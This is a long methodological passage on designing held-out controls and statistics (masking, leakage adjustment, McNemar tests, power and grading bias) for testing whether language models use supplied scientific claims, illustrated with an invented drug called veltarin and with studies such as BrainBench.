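This limits what the masking result can rule out. Consider a program that repeats the previous key if it earned many points and otherwise switches. Masking "85 points" as "some points" would ruin its predictions, because it needs the number. Yet it uses the same crude rule in every gambling task, whatever the instructions say. Oh and Gobet tested two shortcuts, one that uses only the history and one that uses the history and the layout. A drop in performance after masking is evidence against both, but not against a crude rule that uses the numbers.

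They also shuffled the earlier trials, which tests for a different kind of shortcut. In one experiment, participants pick the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the earlier sets doesn't matter. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer depends on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. These results fit a model that responds to order only where order is informative, but there was only one experiment of each type.

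### When the edited prompt is unfamiliar

Removing text also produces a prompt unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's score can then drop because the prompt is unfamiliar, not because information is missing. Centaur and the smaller models may be especially prone to this, because their developers trained them on millions of choices in fixed formats, always with the values filled in.

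Some of Oh and Gobet's results seem to be examples of this. In an experiment where participants find their way through a subway network, Centaur scored 1.16 with the full prompt, 1.41 with the content masked and 1.30 with only the history (lower is better). The masked prompt contains all the information in the history-only prompt, so a model that understood the placeholders could ignore them and score at least as well as it did with only the history. At least 0.11 of the 0.25 that Centaur lost through masking therefore can't be due to missing information.

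The smaller models showed the same reversal in the subway task and in one gambling task. In two other experiments, they did better with the content masked than with only the instructions removed. Oh and Gobet suggest that a model may read "some points" as a real value, or may misinterpret full descriptions of trials when it has no instructions. Most experiments didn't show this reversal, but that doesn't prove the prompts were harmless, because a bare list of key presses is also a strange prompt.

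Researchers met this problem earlier with images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues studied which pixels matter to a program that recognizes objects. Blanking out pixels lowers the program's accuracy, but this may be because it was never trained on pictures with blanks. They therefore blanked out the same share of pixels in the training pictures and trained a new program on them. Most of the useful information survived even when 90 percent of the pixels were removed at random, since the new program was still right about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for one trained and tested on whole pictures.

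Retraining, however, measures what a new model can learn from the remaining input, while the experimenter may want to know what the original model used. Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed a way to avoid this problem for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They included inputs with missing words in the model's training from the start, so that such inputs would be familiar to the model when they tested it.

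Either method would be practical for models like Oh and Gobet's, the smaller of which took only a few hours to train on a single processor. If a model trained on masked transcripts scored much better on masked prompts than the existing models do, much of the drop Oh and Gobet reported would come from unfamiliarity with masking. If it scored about the same, missing information would be the better explanation.

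Most experimenters can't retrain the model they are testing. The training data of large general models includes many forms and templates with blanks, so placeholders may confuse these models less, but confusion is still a risk. Filling the gap with ordinary sentences, as placebo claims do, reduces that risk.

An experimenter can check how much a model depends on the results it was given by removing them in several ways. Suppose a model is right on 96 of 100 veltarin-like trials with the results in the prompt. Replacing each result with "[removed]" lowers its score to 49, deleting the sentences lowers it to 58, and substituting neutral sentences such as "The researchers compared kidney function in the two groups" lowers it to 74. If none of these versions leaks the outcome, the model can get about 74 right without the results. An experimenter who tried only "[removed]" would attribute the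 whole 47-point drop to the missing results, although about 25 points came from the way the text was edited. The experimenter should repeat the runs before relying on the 74, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be a little too high.

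## Calculating the effect and allowing for leakage

The claims effect is the gain in accuracy from adding the claims when the results are withheld. A positive effect may mean that the model reasoned from the claims, but it may also mean that some claims still reveal the result after redaction. Audits rarely catch every such hint. Researchers who study explanations written by language models had the same problem and tried to correct for it in their calculations.

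### A score for explanations that give away the answer

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps an observer predict that answer. The observer, called the simulator, was usually another language model. An explanation can help simply by containing the answer. For example, one question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which points to the option "exhaustion".

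In their causal diagram, the simulator's success depends on the question, the meaning of the explanation, and any leak of the answer. They want to measure only the effect of the meaning. To remove the effect of the question, they subtract the simulator's score on the question alone. To remove the effect of leaks, they calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak the answer and explanations that don't.

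They flag an explanation as leaking if the simulator can pick the model's answer from the explanation alone. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if the simulator is right on item *i* with the question and the explanation, and *bᵢ* be 1 if it is right with the question alone (otherwise each is 0). With *n*₁ flagged and *n*₀ unflagged items, the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is

LAS₁ = (1/*n*₁) Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), summed over flagged items

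LAS₀ = (1/*n*₀) Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), summed over unflagged items

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Both groups count equally so that the larger one doesn't dominate. The simulator flagged about 85 percent of human explanations in a set of common-sense questions and 97 percent in a set of natural language inference items.

Adjusting for leakage can change the assessment of an explanation method. On the inference items, the simulator was right 93.7 percent of the time with one method's explanations, but the method's LAS was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulator. With human explanations, the simulator was right 98.4 percent of the time, and the LAS was +4.3 points.

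### The same calculation for supplied claims

In a held-out control, the supplied claims replace the explanation. The target is the true result rather than the model's own answer, because the experimenter wants to know whether the claims help the model get the result right. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) had already made a similar change in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* by scoring explanations against the correct answers.

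Suppose an experimenter has 200 questions about trials like veltarin's, each with four options. The model gets 60 right without the claims and 100 with them, a gain of 20 percentage points. In a third run, a model receives only the claims and the options, not the question, and picks the true result for 80 questions, which form the flagged group.

| Group | Questions | Right without claims | Right with claims | Gain in points |
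|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 24 | 60 | 45.0 |
| Unflagged | 120 | 36 | 40 | 3.3 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 100 | 20.0 |

The average of the two groups' gains is (45 + 3.3)/2, or 24.2 points, so the "adjusted" effect is larger than the raw one. This happens because flagged questions, which may contain leaks, make up 40 percent of the set but 50 percent of the average. The average also doesn't show that 36 of the 40 additional correct answers in this example came from flagged questions. The experimenter should therefore report the two gains separately, with the size of each group.

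Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, also criticize the averaging. They find it unclear how an average over the two groups solves the problem, and point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks and misleadingly high if all but one do. Suppose 199 of the 200 questions leak, and the leaks raise accuracy on them from 30 to 100 percent, a gain of 70 points. If the answer to the other question doesn't change, the average is 35 points. If that answer goes from wrong to right, the average is 85, and if it goes from right to wrong, −15.

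In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) tested the score on deliberately bad explanations of whether a sentence fits a picture. A program given only the answer, without the sentence or the picture, wrote explanations that scored 0.068. When it was given all three, its explanations scored 0.047. The difference is small, but the explanations written from the answer alone should have scored lower.

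### Faults of the leakage flag

Some flags are due to luck. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so it would flag about 50 of the 200 questions even if no claim revealed a result. If the claims reveal the result for *m* questions and the model guesses on the rest, the expected number of flags is *m* + (200 − *m*)/4. This equals 80 when *m* is 40, so half of the flags in the example could be lucky guesses.

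Lucky flags also distort the gains. The claims-only run and the full run use the same claims, so claims that happen to nudge the model toward the right option in one run will often do so in the other. Grouping questions by the claims-only run puts these lucky hits in the flagged group and the misses in the unflagged group, which makes the flagged gain too high and the unflagged gain too low.

To reduce the role of luck, the experimenter can do the claims-only run five times, with the options in a different order each time, and flag a question only if the model is right at least four times. A model that guessed at random would do this with a probability of 1/64, so about 3 of the 200 questions would be flagged by chance. A model may still consistently prefer the option that sounds most plausible. A run with the options alone shows how often that preference gives the right answer.

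A more serious fault, which the guessers in leakage audits share, is that the check flags claims that imply the result as well as claims that restate it. A model may work out the result from the claims about the enzyme, which is the reasoning the experimenter hoped to find, but the check would also flag a leftover sentence saying that veltarin protects the kidney. When the claims are enough to settle the answer, a model that reasons well will be right in the claims-only run too, so most of its gain will be in the flagged group. We therefore can't treat the 45 points as a measure of leakage or the 3.3 points as a measure of reasoning.

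Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a sign of a bad explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that models could pick the correct answer from a human-written explanation alone in 69 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Adding the question raised accuracy by only 1 to 12 percentage points.

Two people who haven't seen the scores can separate the two kinds of flag by reading the 80 flagged texts and marking those that state the result. The experimenter can also reverse the claim about the enzyme and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The model's answer should stay the same if it came from a leftover statement of the result.

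The flag also misses leaks. Three of the researchers who developed the score took the simulator's place on 600 items. The model had left 214 explanations unflagged, and the researchers judged that 87 of them leaked. So some of the gain in an unflagged group may still come from leaks.

### Measuring information instead of accuracy

Accuracy is a coarse measure because each question can contribute only −1, 0 or 1 to the gain. Suppose the claims raise the model's probability for the true result from 0.10 to 0.35, but a wrong option gets 0.40. The claims helped, but the answer is still wrong, so the question adds nothing to the gain.

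Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, score explanations by probability instead. They first combine the question and the answer into a sentence that gives no reason, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train one model to predict the answer from this baseline sentence and another to predict it from the sentence plus the explanation. If *y* is the answer, *b* the baseline sentence and *r* the explanation, the score is

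REV = log *p*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *p*(*y* | *b*).

The score is positive when the explanation adds information in favor of the answer and negative when it points away from the answer. If the explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is log 1.6, or 0.47 with natural logarithms. On 250 explanations written by GPT-3, REV matched people's judgments 80 percent of the time on whether the explanation supported the answer, while 56 percent of the LAS scores were zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV doesn't measure whether an explanation is true and can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong answer.

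REV needs a different baseline in a held-out control, because its baseline sentence contains the answer. The obvious replacement is the question alone, which gives

log *p*(result | claims, question) − log *p*(result | question).

In the example where the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.35, this measure is log 3.5, or about 1.25. But leaks also affect it. A claim that restates the result might raise the result's probability from 0.05 to 0.99 and add about 3, so the experimenter still needs to report flagged and unflagged questions separately. The measure also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

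*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares both scores with its own, designed to resist leaks. A small model first finds the words that give away the answer. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and the researchers then train an evaluator to rely only on what stays useful across all versions. The table shows the results on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

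| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer combined in a sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a column. REV scored the bare answer higher than the relevant facts. On a set of multiple-choice questions, however, it scored the facts well above the bare answer, so the problem depends on the task. RORA worked well on both sets, but it measures what a specially trained evaluator can learn from a text. An experimenter could use it to compare sets of claims, but not to determine whether the model under test used them.

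### Testing the gain of 3.3 points

On the 120 unflagged questions, the model gave 40 correct answers with the claims and 36 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. To test this, the experimenter needs to know how each answer changed, because the same totals could come from few changes or many. Suppose the model answered 26 questions correctly in both conditions, 70 in neither, 14 only with the claims, and 10 only without them.

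The exact McNemar test uses only the 24 questions whose result changed. If the claims made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin flip. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 is

*p* = 2 × *P*(at least 14 heads in 24 flips) ≈ 0.54.

*MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of medical scanners, uses this exact version when fewer than 25 answers differ and an approximation otherwise. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) uses a one-sided version that tests only for an improvement. That version would give 0.27 here, but an experimenter should use it only if they decided in advance to ignore any harm from the claims.

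A *p*-value of 0.54 doesn't prove that the claims had no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about −4.6 to +11.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 11 points. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used the same kind of test on 400 items, tells readers to interpret such results as "no evidence of effect at n=400".

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for the number of questions needed. If a share *d* of the answers change between conditions and the true gain is *δ*, a test at the usual 5 percent level will detect the gain 80 percent of the time with about

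*N* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²)/*δ*²

questions. In the example, 24 of 120 answers changed, so *d* is 0.20. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes about 620 unflagged questions, or more than 1,000 in total if 60 percent are unflagged. With only 120, the smallest gain the test would detect that reliably is about 11 points. The exact test needs slightly more questions, because in Kotawala's simulations it detected real differences about 3 percentage points less often than the approximate one.

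To argue that the claims have no effect large enough to matter, the experimenter should set a limit in advance, such as 5 points in either direction, and show that the gain is within it. If the true effect is zero and *d* is 0.20, the experimenter needs about 690 unflagged questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing this.

Using the same questions in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, because hard questions tend to be hard with or without the claims. In the example, the standard error of the gain is 4.1 points, but it would have been 6.0 points if each condition had used a different set of 120 questions.

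### Repeated runs and several questions per paper

Some of the 24 changed answers may reflect the randomness in the model's output. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this noise from real differences between questions. If the experimenter runs each of *n* questions *K* times in each condition, the variance of the average gain is

(*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K* + *σ*₀²/*K*)/*n*.

Here *ω*² is how much the true gain varies from question to question, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₀² are the noise with and without the claims. Repeating each question reduces only the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More runs could not reduce it below about 6.6 points, the limit set by *ω*².

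With several runs per question, a question's score can be a fraction such as 3/5, so the McNemar test no longer applies. The experimenter can average each question's runs under each condition, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error of the differences.

Setting the model's temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeats. In one of Miller's examples, which uses true-or-false questions, this removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions, because a question the model got right 60 percent of the time now counts as fully right. The total variance is the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

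A simple check is to run the no-claims condition twice and compare the two scores as if they came from different conditions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If the null test often produces a gain of 3 points, the 3.3-point gain in the example is weak evidence of a real effect.

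A model's answers to questions about the same paper also tend to be right or wrong together. If the claims identify the veltarin trial and the model recalls it, its answers to all four questions about that trial may improve. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test, which had 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

The usual correction multiplies the required number of questions by the design effect,

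1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of questions per paper and ICC is the correlation between the gains on questions from the same paper. With four questions per paper and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, and the 620 unflagged questions become about 1,180. Kotawala shows how large the correction can be. For two models on a benchmark with 14 subjects, the number of questions needed to confirm the gap between them rose from 432 to 13,621, because most of the gap came from particular subjects.

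For the same reason, an experimenter who estimates uncertainty by resampling should draw whole papers at random, each with all its questions. Adding new papers is also more valuable than adding more questions about the same ones.

### Floor and ceiling effects

How much a group can gain depends on its starting score. Both groups in the example start at 30 percent, so either could gain up to 70 points. If the unflagged questions had started at 95 percent, they could gain at most 5 points, and a gain of 3.3 points would be two-thirds of that maximum. Hase and colleagues warn against comparing their scores across datasets for this reason. One of their methods scored low on leaking explanations partly because those explanations came with questions whose answers were already easy to guess.

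The opposite problem occurs when the questions are too hard. If predicting a trial's result takes clinical knowledge that the model lacks, the model will guess with or without the claims, and the effect will be zero even if it understood every claim.

Dividing the gain by the room for improvement gives 64 percent for the flagged group and 5 percent for the unflagged one. This helps when the groups start at different levels, but it is unstable near the ceiling, where a rise from 98 to 99 percent counts as a gain of 50 percent. It is better to choose questions of medium difficulty in a pilot study and then run both conditions again on those questions. If the experimenter instead keeps the questions the model got wrong without the claims and reuses those answers as the baseline, the score will rise even if the claims do nothing. A model that is right half the time by chance would appear to improve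 from 0 to 50 percent.

### When people or models grade the answers

Free-text answers make flags from lucky guesses rare, but someone has to decide whether each answer is right. One grader may accept "Veltarin probably slowed the decline, though not by much" and another may mark it wrong. The experimenter should write rules for partly right answers in advance and have at least two graders mark the same sample of answers.

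The share of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the 600 explanations that both a model and the researchers checked for leaks, the two agreed 78 percent of the time. The model flagged 64 percent of the items and the researchers 71 percent, so chance alone would produce 56 percent agreement, and kappa is only 0.50. Sia and colleagues reported a similar value, 0.51 on a version of kappa for more than two graders, when three people judged whether a sentence fit a picture. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

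Grading errors usually shrink the measured effect. Suppose a grader accepts a share *s* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is *A*, the measured accuracy is *f* + (*s* − *f*)*A*, so the measured gain is the true gain times *s* − *f*. With *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1, a true gain of 20 points is measured as 16.

Grading errors that differ between the conditions are worse, because they can create an effect that isn't there. Answers written with the claims in the prompt may sound more expert, and a grader may be more lenient with them. If true accuracy is 30 percent in both conditions, but the grader accepts 20 percent of wrong answers with the claims and only 10 percent without them, the measured gain is 7 points. Graders, whether people or models, should see the answers in random order, without knowing which condition each came from. Answers that quote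 the claims will still reveal their condition, so the experimenter can ask the model to state its prediction in one sentence and show graders only that sentence.

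## Limits that come with scientific questions

Some problems come from the science itself, so careful prompt editing and grading cannot remove them. For example, withholding a result does little when the remaining claims are enough to calculate it.

### When the claims settle the answer

Suppose two moons circle an invented planet. The inner moon completes an orbit in 2 days, and the outer moon is four times as far from the planet. The prompt also states Kepler's third law, which relates the time *T* a moon takes to its distance *r*:

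*T*² ∝ *r*³.

The model has to find how long the outer moon takes to complete an orbit. Four cubed is 64 and the square root of 64 is 8, so the outer moon takes 8 × 2 = 16 days. Even if an editor deletes every sentence that mentions the 16 days, the law and the two inputs still determine the answer.

Under the earlier test, a fact is outcome-bearing if a reader who knows nothing about the subject could answer the question from it. That test fails here because anyone with a calculator can get 16 from the law without knowing any astronomy. The law is still not a leak, because the experimenter wants the model to use it.

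Suppose the editor has missed a remark that the outer moon moves at half the speed of the inner one. The outer moon has four times as far to go at half the speed, so its orbit takes 8 times as long, which again gives 16 days. The remark is a leak because it lets a model reach the answer without using the law, and because astronomers would have learned the speed from the same observations that gave them the 16 days.

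Counting the steps of reasoning doesn't separate the two cases. The count is only a rough guide to how difficult a problem is for a particular reader. Applying the law takes a cube, a square root and a multiplication, and calculating the speed takes a division and a multiplication, but a physicist who remembers that four times the distance means eight times the period needs only one step. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about school mathematics. A model may have to reason through a problem if it has seen only three of the same kind, but can solve it by completing a familiar pattern if it has seen 10,000.

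Two more useful questions are whether a forecaster would have had the fact before the result, and whether the model's answer depends on the claim. The experimenter can test the second by changing the law in the prompt. If *T* is proportional to *r*² in this planetary system, the outer moon takes 16 × 2 = 32 days. A model that uses the stated law will answer 32, while one that uses the leaked speed or remembers Kepler's law will answer 16. Changing an input but keeping the original law would not distinguish these methods. If the inner moon took 3 days, all three would give 24.

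Claims can also determine an answer without a formula. If a laboratory measures a reaction at rising concentrations and the yield goes up each time, a model can rank the results just by extending the trend. Tu and colleagues had experts avoid such comparisons when choosing data for the ranking tasks.

### When nobody can predict the result

Conversely, even good claims may not be enough for a model to answer correctly. *SciPredict* has 405 questions covering 33 subfields of physics, biology and chemistry. Models got 14 to 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent. Giving the models background information raised their scores by only 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. About 40 percent of the questions are multiple-choice with three or four options, so if each has one right option, guessing on those alone would give an overall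 score of 10 to 13 percent.

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 such questions right without the claims, 20 with them and 98 when the prompt also contains the results. A model that can only copy would get these scores, but so would a good scientist who can't predict the results and reads them when they are available. The control then provides no evidence about whether the model copies when it could have reasoned.

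The highest scores Sehwag and colleagues published are 25.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 23.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, both models from late 2025. Newer models still have difficulty predicting laboratory results. On Tu and colleagues' 100 public tasks, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average for random rankings, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 0.478. Safety filters stopped it on 56 tasks, so its score is an estimate from the other 44. The 13 set-ups clearly beat random ranking on only 34 to 52 percent of the tasks they completed. Tu and colleagues chose most of the tasks partly for their difficulty, so scores on ordinary experiments might be higher.

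The predictability of a result can depend on what the laboratory measures. Two of the unpublished tasks were about electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge in a battery. All 13 set-ups scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking the electrolytes by conductivity, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages they withstand. A held-out control could work well for conductivity but would be nearly useless for the voltage range.

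The control can work better in some fields than in others. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether ideas would help or hurt in 82 percent of cases. Its predictions accounted for 94 percent of the variation in results on a task of detecting toxic comments, but only 39 percent on a task of identifying dog breeds.

An experimenter can ask experts to pick out the predictable questions before running the control. In *SciPredict*, experts rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. They correctly predicted about 5 percent of the outcomes they rated least feasible and about 80 percent of those they rated most feasible. The models' own ratings did not help, since their accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave. But the models did better on questions the experts rated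 as predictable.

However, the most predictable outcomes often follow from established principles, so the claims may fully determine them, as Kepler's law determines the moon's orbit. The most useful questions are those where the claims make one result much more likely but not certain.

A positive control, a test in which the claims are known to matter, can show whether the model can use claims at all. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a DeepSeek model to forecast how much a small learning program would improve if it also received the squares of its inputs. Adding the squares raised the program's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on average when the pattern in the data was curved, and lowered it by 1.1 points when the pattern was a straight line. The model's forecasts were off by 6.4 points on average when it was given only a description of the experiment, and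 by 3.8 points when a note also revealed the type of pattern.

In the main part of the study, Ning and colleagues tested explanations that AI models had written for 336 other experiments, and could not confirm that these made forecasts more accurate. The positive control showed that the forecasting model can use a good explanation, so the AI-written ones may have contained little that helped.

Chance also limits how accurate any forecast can be. *TasteVal* (2026) estimated this limit for machine-learning experiments by running 24 of them nine times each with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Drug trials have a similar limit. Many enroll just enough patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the expected benefit. Even a forecaster who knew that veltarin has this benefit would be wrong about one such trial in five.

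### When published results favor "yes"

Journals favor successful studies, and researchers tend to test ideas they expect to work, so a model can score well by always predicting success. In one of Ning and colleagues' experiments, models proposed changes to a learning program and made 111 predictions about the direction of the effect. Of these, 109 predicted an improvement. The models were right 65 times, compared with 64 if they had predicted an improvement every time.

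Choosing equal numbers of successes and failures removes this advantage, but the failures that journals publish may not be typical. Suppose 100 trials succeed and 100 fail, and 40 in each group are large. Journals publish all the successes and all the large failures, but only 15 of the 60 small failures. Large trials then make up 40 percent of the published successes and 73 percent of the published failures. A model that answers "no" for large trials and "yes" for small ones would be right on about 66 percent of a balanced set of published trials, even though size is unrelated to success across all 200.

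The forecasting prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) forbids the model to infer results from omissions or from "the fact that execution may already have happened". Telling a model to disregard these cues may work no better than telling it to forget what it learned after a certain date.

Comparing possible results of the same study is safer. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) does this with BrainBench. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts published in 2023 and changed the results but not the background or methods, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases". The test is to tell the real abstract from the altered one. Both versions describe the same published study, so knowing that it was published doesn't help identify the real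 one.

The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, as the model's choice. The 15 models, all now long outdated, averaged 81.4 percent. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4 percent, or 66.2 percent when the researchers counted only the answers with the highest self-rated expertise.

An altered abstract can still contain clues to the original. If an editor changes "decreases" to "increases" but leaves a later mention of "this decrease", a model can spot the change without knowing any neuroscience. The instructions therefore required editors to change everything that could reveal the original. Luo and colleagues also showed the models only the sentences with the altered results, and accuracy fell sharply, so odd wording in those sentences can't explain most of the models' 81.4 percent accuracy. Accuracy also fell when they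 mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so the models had used information about the particular study.

The background in an abstract may contain hints about the result, because scientists write it after they know the result and tend to choose background that leads up to it. Removing or swapping the background takes away both these hints and the description of the methods, so neither check shows which of the two the models used.

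Luo and colleagues looked for memorized text by comparing each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorized it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models with known training data, texts from that data often looked the same as texts from outside it, so the check may miss a paper that appeared only once in the training data.

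Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and all the BrainBench abstracts, and it still beat the human experts.

Later work raised doubts about what the scores measure. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't need text in a form people could read. The original results fit this view, since the same questions tended to be hard for different models (an average correlation of 0.75), but difficulty for models was only weakly related to difficulty for people (0.15).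 A high score therefore does not show that a model reasoned as a neuroscientist would. The models may still have used the methods, because a model could learn how methods relate to results from reversed text.

Tu and colleagues' ranking tasks also compare results within a study, so a model can't rank 13 versions of a reaction by expecting all to succeed. Their 16 tasks from unpublished experiments avoid selection by journals, but the researchers still chose what to try.

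### When there is only one discovery

Some of the most impressive claims about AI in science involve a single discovery, such as Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails. One success is very little evidence of how often a system succeeds. If it solves all *n* of the problems it tries, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is

0.025^(1/*n*).

When a system solves every problem in a test, the lower limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is 2.5 percent for one problem, 48 percent for five and 69 percent for ten. These figures assume that nobody picked the problems after seeing which ones the system solved, but developers have a strong incentive to publicize successes.

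Reruns can't turn one discovery into several, but they can show which parts of the prompt it depended on. Suppose a laboratory finds that veltarin fails in patients who have just taken antibiotics, because bacteria in the gut have to convert the drug into its active form. Before the laboratory publishes this, an AI system proposes the same explanation. The experimenter runs it 20 times with each version of the prompt:

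| Prompt | Runs that give the explanation |
|---|---|
| Question and all the background | 16 |
| Without a passage on how gut bacteria vary between people | 15 |
| Without a passage on a similar drug that gut bacteria activate | 2 |
| Question with background on an unrelated drug | 1 |
| Question alone | 1 |

The system's answer clearly depended on the passage about the similar drug. A person has to read that passage to judge how much the system still had to work out. Here it only had to apply a known mechanism to a new drug, which is a useful idea but a small inference. The reruns don't show whether it could make a similar inference in another field.

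Agreement between runs is also not evidence that an answer is right. When Ning and colleagues added an explanation to the description of a drug-chemistry experiment, the average difference between two forecasts of the same result fell by 64.5 percent, but the average error hardly changed, from 0.0206 to 0.0204. An explanation borrowed from another run of the same kind of experiment reduced the difference almost as much, by 59.1 percent, also without making the forecasts noticeably more accurate.

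The only real remedy is to collect more discoveries. A laboratory could list ten unpublished findings before anyone writes a prompt, run the system the same number of times on each, and report all ten results. If that isn't possible, the report should present the discovery as a single case and state which parts of the prompt it depended on.

### When the model follows false claims

A model that relies on the claims it is given will also follow false ones. If the prompt states that the enzyme prevents scarring, a model passes the claim-flip test by predicting that veltarin will fail. But if the enzyme actually drives the scarring, that prediction is a bad forecast for the real drug.

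In Ning and colleagues' positive control, the model used a note that gave the wrong type of pattern, and its average error was 8.2 points, compared with 6.4 without a note. The researchers knew which note was true because they had designed the data, but a scientist with a new theory about an enzyme doesn't know whether the theory is true.

A correct prediction doesn't show that the claims are true either. Suppose veltarin also lowers blood pressure, which protects the kidneys. The trial could then succeed even if the enzyme has nothing to do with scarring, and a model that reasoned correctly from the false claim would get the right answer.

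*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) found mismatches between predictions and mechanisms in invented worlds where the true mechanism was known. In 20 trials, models made ten correct predictions, but in six of these they had the wrong mechanism. In three other trials, they found the right mechanism but predicted wrongly. The mismatch can therefore occur in both directions, but the study is too small to show how common it is, and it is unfinished, with only 23 of 60 planned runs attempted.

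To find out which of two mechanisms is right, researchers need an experiment that would give different results under each. AI systems often skip this step. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which has models design experiments in simulated versions of real laboratories, Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting a mechanism without such a test.

Suppose a patient trial of veltarin has an 80 percent chance of success whether the drug works only through the enzyme or through blood pressure. A success then leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged. Researchers could also give the drug to animals that lack the enzyme. The chance that it protects their kidneys might be 10 percent if it works only through the enzyme and 80 percent if it works through blood pressure. If it does protect them, the odds shift by a factor of eight toward blood pressure.
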